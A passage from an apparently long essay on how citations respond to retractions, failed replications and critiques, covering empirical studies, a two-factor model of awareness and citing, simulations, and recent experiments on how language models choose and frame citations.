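But those 70 papers aren't a clean comparison group. Asemi is an author of both the flagged and the unflagged papers, and the same four researchers had reported concerns about all 172 to the journals in 2019. If doubts about his work spread from the flagged papers to the unflagged ones, both groups would lose citations and comparing them would not reveal the full effect. The spillover Clancy describes makes this plausible. The study is also a weak test of retraction itself, because only 23 papers had the strongest kind of notice. Its authors think the result generalises because the trials appeared in 65 journals, but Jodi Schneider, who worked on the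 5.4% study, isn't convinced that it does.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether publicity after retraction reduces citations of retracted articles. They compared each of 144 retracted articles that had at least four news mentions after retraction with three similar retracted articles that had no mentions. Citations of the articles in the news rose relative to the others. The change from before to after retraction was about 1.9 times as large for the articles in the news, according to the main part of their statistical model. The differences for blogs and X (formerly Twitter) were in the same direction but not significant.

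The extra citations don't show that news coverage makes people believe retracted papers. Most of the coverage included the retraction notice, and some of the extra citations probably came from editorials and papers about research misconduct. Zheng and colleagues didn't separate critical citations from supportive ones. Papers that attract news coverage may also be on fast-growing subjects, such as COVID-19.

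Zheng and colleagues also found no significant change in citations after retraction for the articles without mentions. This can be consistent with a fall of 60% because the comparisons are different. Journals took about two and a half years on average to retract these articles, so many were still at an age when a paper's citations normally rise. An article whose citations stay flat at that age can still be losing many citations relative to similar papers that weren't retracted. Zheng and colleagues compared retracted articles only with other retracted articles, so their study can't measure that loss.

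### Why citations can fall while most of them ignore the retraction

Suppose a paper would have received 100 citations over some period if no one had retracted it. After the retraction it receives 40, and about 5% of those, or two, mention the retraction. The retraction has then prevented 60 citations, while 38 papers still cite the work without saying that it was retracted.

The 5.4% figure is a poor measure of how many researchers know about retractions. Most people who learn about a retraction stop citing the paper, so they don't appear in the data, and those who still cite it are mostly people who never heard about the retraction. Still, 38 of the 40 citations don't mention the retraction, so readers who find the paper through them won't learn that it was retracted.

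The same calculation can be made for failed replications. If citations fall by 14% and 12% of the remaining citing papers acknowledge the failure, then out of 100 papers that would have cited the original study, 14 don't cite it, about 10 cite it and mention the failure, and 76 cite it without mentioning the failure. So roughly a quarter respond to a failed replication, compared with over 60% for a retraction. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different fields and from studies with different methods. It also assumes that the failed replications and retractions caused the declines in citations.

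The share of citations that mention a problem is a poor measure of correction by itself. It is lower for retractions than for failed replications, even though retractions seem to have a much larger effect.

### What makes a retraction different from a critique

Part of the difference is that authors can reasonably keep citing the original paper after a failed replication and explain why. This is much harder to justify after a retraction, especially when the data were fabricated. A fall in citations after a retraction therefore doesn't show how authors would respond to an ordinary critique, even an equally strong one.

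A retraction notice is also attached to the paper, so readers who visit the journal's website should see it and software can look for it. Since 2019, the reference manager Zotero has warned users when a paper in its database has been retracted. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest a similar alert for replications but note that this would be harder to build, because someone has to judge which studies count as relevant replications. An alert for critiques that make a conceptual argument or dispute only one claim in a paper would be harder still.

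Cor and Sood studied a case with serious, public errors but no retractions. In 2011, *Nature Neuroscience* published an analysis of 157 neuroscience articles that had compared one effect with another. About half (79) had taken one significant result and one non-significant result as proof that the two effects differed, the same mistake as in the example of 25 and 10. The mistake could have seriously affected the results of about two thirds of the 79.

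Over the next two years, the articles with the error gained about three citations a year relative to those without it. The difference was no longer significant after three years, but there was never a sign of a decline. Cor and Sood also checked 97 later papers that cited one of the faulty articles, and only one mentioned a problem.

These numbers are worse than those for failed replications, probably because the 2011 analysis was about an error common to many papers. Few of its readers would have connected it with the article they were about to cite. Some of the 97 papers may also have relied on results that the error didn't affect.

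Most critiques in alignment research are closer to this case than to a retraction, since machine learning conferences hardly ever retract papers. But some critiques, such as those of contrast-consistent search, name the work they criticize, which should make the two easier to connect. A formal retraction would probably be less visible in a field that relies on preprints because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, authors who read a saved copy or a preprint version may never see the notice on the journal's website.

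## Models and experiments on why critiques are missed

Authors can miss an ordinary critique as easily as a retraction notice, but they may also leave one out for at least three other reasons. They may have read it and found it weak, they may be citing the original for something the critique doesn't address, or they may want to avoid weakening their own case. A link from the original to the critique would help authors who didn't know the critique existed, but it would have little effect on those who left it out on purpose.

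### What each explanation predicts

| Why authors omit the critique | Co-citation share | Citation context |
|---|---|---|
| They never saw it | Higher among specialists, and rising as the news spreads | States the original claim as settled |
| They found it weak | Low if they ignore it, high if they answer it | Relies on the claim, and some authors defend it |
| They cite the original for something else | Low even if everyone knows about the critique | Refers to a method, a dataset or another result |
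| It weakens their case | Lowest in papers that most need the claim, even among specialists | Relies on the claim and cites only the evidence for it |

Authors can omit a critique for different reasons, so a low share by itself doesn't favour any row. Comparing papers that depend on the disputed claim with papers that mention it in passing would help. If authors omit critiques to protect their case, papers that depend on the claim should cite the critique less often. If authors omit critiques because they don't know about them, those papers should cite it more often, because people who depend on a claim usually know the topic better.

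### A two-factor model

Let k be the share of later citing authors who know about the critique, and let c be the share of those authors who cite it. If nobody cites a critique without knowing about it, then

co-citation share = k × c

Suppose the share is 10%, the lower end of the 10% to 15% found for critical letters in leading journals. This could mean that 20% of the authors know about the critique and half of those cite it, or that all of them know about it and only 10% cite it. Citation counts can't distinguish these cases because they measure only the product of the share who know about the critique and the share of those who cite it.

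If a prominent link made every author aware of the critique, the share could rise to 50% under the first explanation but would stay at 10% under the second. The 50% figure is optimistic, because the authors who already know about the critique are probably those most interested in the dispute.

The 10% is a share of all citing papers, including those that don't rely on the disputed claim. If only 40 of every 100 citing papers rely on it, and all ten that cite the critique are among those 40, then a quarter of the papers that should mention the critique do so.

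To separate k from c, researchers need people who certainly know about the critique. For them k is 1, so the share who cite it is c.

### Showing researchers the evidence

An experiment can ensure that people know about contrary evidence by showing it to them. McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) recorded psychologists' beliefs before and after four large replication projects reported their results. The University of Alabama's record of the thesis on this work, *Pscyologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beleifs After Replication Evidence* (2021), lists 1,096 participants. The participants read summaries of studies that other researchers were about to replicate. For each study, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, the threshold for a nontrivial effect.

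UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021) reports that the psychologists in the study changed their minds in the right direction and predicted well how much they would do so. They changed their minds less than they would have under a Bayesian model that assumes trust in the replications. But the researchers found no evidence that participants became more critical of a replication when this would have protected their earlier beliefs, or that personal investment in an effect made them change their minds less.

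This is some evidence against the idea that researchers simply dismiss unwelcome results, but the survey measured beliefs, not citations. Changing a survey answer has no consequences for a researcher, while citing a critique of a method you have just used might draw objections from reviewers. Large replications by many laboratories are also harder to dismiss than a typical critique. Participants who changed their beliefs less than the model implied they should may have had good reasons not to fully trust the replications.

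Researchers can also misjudge mixed evidence in good faith. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, described sets of four experiments on the same theory to psychology researchers. The more results were statistically significant, the more the participants believed the theory. A direct replication, which repeats the original procedure, affected their belief more than a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in a different way.

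Many participants underestimated the evidence for a theory when at least one of the results was significant. This error would make people judge the original claim too harshly, so it can't explain why they would ignore a failed replication. The paper's abstract had "overestimate" instead of "underestimate", and a *Correction* appeared only in 2025. Anyone who relied on the abstract before then would have reported the opposite of the finding.

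### A laboratory that didn't cite its own results

The clearest case of researchers leaving out critiques they knew about comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the belief that β-amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

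Of the 214 citations to experimental data on the claim, 94% went to four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, and 6% went to six papers with data against it. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. The critical data weren't obviously weak. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients and reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The other seven patients had at most five affected fibres each, in samples that typically contain thousands.

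Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. One of the two reported that immune cells invading the muscle produced β-amyloid, including in other inflammatory muscle diseases. Its authors never cited those data again, although they made 104 citations about β-amyloid to other papers with experimental data. They knew about their own results, so here k is 1 and c is 0. They may have come to think the results were wrong or irrelevant, but Greenberg found no paper that disputed the critical data.

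Other researchers' omissions are harder to interpret. In 17 papers about animal or cell models of the disease, 31 of the 32 citations to experimental data went to the four papers that supported the claim. The researchers using these models needed the claim to justify them, so they had a motive to leave out evidence against it. But they may also have learned about the topic from reviews that cited only one side. Greenberg traced every chain in the network in which one paper cites another, which cites a third, and so on. Four review papers by a single research group lay on 95% of these chains.

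If so, when the people who write reviews choose to omit a critique, everyone else can remain unaware of it. This makes k among newcomers depend on c among review writers, so the two factors in the model aren't independent.

Greenberg also simulated a network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. In that network, a standard measure ranked five of the six critical papers as highly influential, or "authorities". This result was nearly guaranteed, because the measure is based on citations and he had added citations. The real network is stronger evidence, but it covers only one belief, and a second investigator checked Greenberg's extraction of the text and citations for only 17% of the papers.

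### Copied references and second-hand claims

Authors may miss a critique because they copy references from earlier papers instead of searching the literature. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to use misprints in citations to estimate how common this copying is. Two authors are very unlikely to make the same misprint by chance, so a misprint that appears in many reference lists has probably spread by copying.

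Simkin and Roychowdhury examined a famous paper with 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained misprints, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct. If everyone who made a new misprint had read the paper, and everyone who repeated one hadn't, then 45/196, or about 23%, of the citing authors had read it. They explain in *An introduction to the theory of citing* that this calculation assumes nobody introduces a new misprint while copying. Their own estimate is about 20%.

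This estimate may be too low, because someone can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from another paper's list. An earlier study by Broadus points to less copying. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes his sample of 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and a work whose title the book had misquoted. Only 34 of them (23%) repeated the error. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* replies that many of the others may have copied the reference from a third source, where the title was correct.

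Copying references from earlier papers could keep a critique from being cited. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of existing papers citing the original also cite the critique. Of the authors now citing the original, 80% copy the reference from an existing paper chosen at random, along with the critique if it is there. The other 20% search for themselves, and half of them cite the critique. The critique is then cited in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% of new papers that cite the original, compared with 50% among authors who searched.

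If these habits continued, the share would rise slowly towards 50%, so copying would slow the spread of a critique but not stop it. But the co-citation shares for critical letters in leading journals fell over time, so such copying can't be the whole explanation.

Authors may also pick up claims second-hand. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens measured how faithfully citing sentences report earlier findings. They matched each citing sentence with the closest sentence about results or conclusions in the cited paper and scored the match from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). They found about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year that cited the same claim. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original.

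The papers that cited an intermediary scored an average of 0.06 points lower on a five-point scale, a small effect, and they tended to be less faithful when the intermediary was less faithful too. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens call this a "telephone effect", after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. They acknowledge that citing an intermediary doesn't prove that the citing authors read it.

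The study doesn't measure how often authors miss critiques, because a sentence that repeats a refuted claim word for word would get a perfect score for faithfulness. It suggests that authors take some of their wording from other people's summaries, so they could miss a dispute that those summaries omit.

### Two simulations

Simulations can show what would happen if authors behaved in a certain way, but not whether they do. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023) simulated the effects of rhetorical citing, or citing to persuade readers, in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*.

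In each of 1,000 rounds, one simulated author reads the 120 papers that look best out of 600. A paper's apparent quality is its true quality, from 0 to 1, adjusted for how well it fits the author's topic and for random error. Each citation the paper already has adds 0.001. After reading a paper, the author learns its true quality and cites the paper if that quality exceeds a personal threshold. The author then fills any remaining places in a list of 40 references with the papers that have the most rhetorical value, which depends mainly on how well they support the author's argument.

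Rhetorical citing made citations about 31% less unequal and more than doubled the turnover in reference lists, compared with a world where authors cite only papers that influenced them. It also raised the correlation between citations and quality by 0.026, but this small gain largely disappeared under some other settings, such as when citation counts had a stronger effect on apparent quality.

In the simulation, no paper disputes another and no new papers enter the literature. Bao and Teplitskiy also say they left out misinformation, but their assumptions still suggest how a critique might fare. An original with 300 citations gets a bonus of 0.3, about twice the average paper's true quality of 0.14. A new critique gets no bonus, so fewer authors would read it even if it were equally good. Rhetorical citing could help the critique if authors used it to promote a rival method, or hurt it if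 they relied on the original and preferred to cite something else.

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) tests an earlier model of how news of a retraction spreads. Each simulated person either hasn't heard of a false finding, believes it, or knows it was retracted. When two people meet, a believer can pass on the finding to someone who hasn't heard it, and someone who knows about the retraction can tell a believer. People who have never heard of the finding can't learn about the retraction, because the model assumes nobody would bother to tell them.

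People share new information for only a limited time, so some believers never hear about the retraction. One surprising result is that a later retraction works better. By then more people believe the finding, so the retraction is relevant to more people and spreads more easily.

Memon and colleagues inferred that real retractions should be more effective for well-known papers. They compared 5,256 retracted papers with other papers from the same journal, year and field that had the same number of citations at the time of retraction. The highly cited retracted papers lost more citations over the next five years, but this would happen even if every paper lost the same percentage, so percentage losses are a better test. These were larger for papers with more than 30 citations before retraction than for papers with one to eight, but the group in between didn't differ clearly from either.

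If critiques spread in the same way, authors should be more likely to know about critiques of famous papers. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" fits this prediction because it is highly visible, but Nakkiran's reply on adversarial examples doesn't, because it has few citations even though the paper it criticizes is famous. The model also assumes that everyone who hears about a retraction accepts it. People often hear about a critique and reject it, so a model of critiques would need another group for people who know about the critique and still believe the claim.

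### Language models as citers

Language models now seem to write some of the references in research papers. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) mentions that the company GPTZero found 100 fabricated citations in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025. A language model may also choose real references differently from a human author.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and hid each of the 63,944 citing sentences in turn. Six language models tried to fill the gaps with new sentences citing real papers. They received the sentences on either side, the section heading, basic details of the paper and the number of works to cite. Another language model then labelled every sentence, whether written by a human or a model, as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

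About 19% of the human citations were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the six models' citations. The models wrote a supporting sentence where a human had written a contrasting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, but made the opposite change in only 3.6% to 7.6%. Giving one of the models, GPT-5.1, access to web search made almost no difference.

This isn't enough to conclude that language models avoid criticism. "Contrasting" sentences included those about any rival method or baseline that a paper tries to improve on, such as "our method beats theirs". The human authors also knew what they wanted to say, while the models had to predict it from the surrounding text. That might have led the models to write more sentences that merely mention a paper, since these are the most common kind, but it doesn't easily explain why five of the six models wrote more supporting sentences than the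 humans did.

The age of the cited papers may matter more for critiques. When the models wrote contrasting sentences, they cited work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work humans cited in theirs. A critique is newer than the paper it disputes, so a preference for older papers would tend to leave critiques out.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether language models favour the same papers when given all the candidates. They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a larger one. In each prompt, they gave the model the titles and abstracts of 30 randomly chosen papers and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. They replaced the authors' names, shuffled the publication years and hid the citation counts so that the models couldn't simply pick famous work.

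The twelve most cited papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choices. Eleven models from three companies tended to cite many of the same papers, so combining several models removed less than half of the excess over random choice. Eight human experts who saw some of the same panels showed no comparable preference. But one of them completed 41 of the experts' 53 panels, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

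Neither study tested pairs of original claims and refutations. The second study can't show whether critiques would be among the papers that models tend to cite or the ones they tend to leave out. If models leave out a particular critique, switching to another model might not help, because different models tend to cite similar papers. Samsonau claims that language models are as likely to cite retracted papers as any others, because they can't check a paper's status while writing, but doesn't test this.

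Researchers could easily adapt the panels to include both an original paper and its refutation, then count how often a model that cites the original also cites the refutation. Since the model is given both abstracts, the result would be a direct estimate of c. Human experts could do the same task. Running the test without the ten-citation limit would also be useful. In pilot runs without a limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear preference among them, so they might leave out a refutation only when the number of citations is limited.
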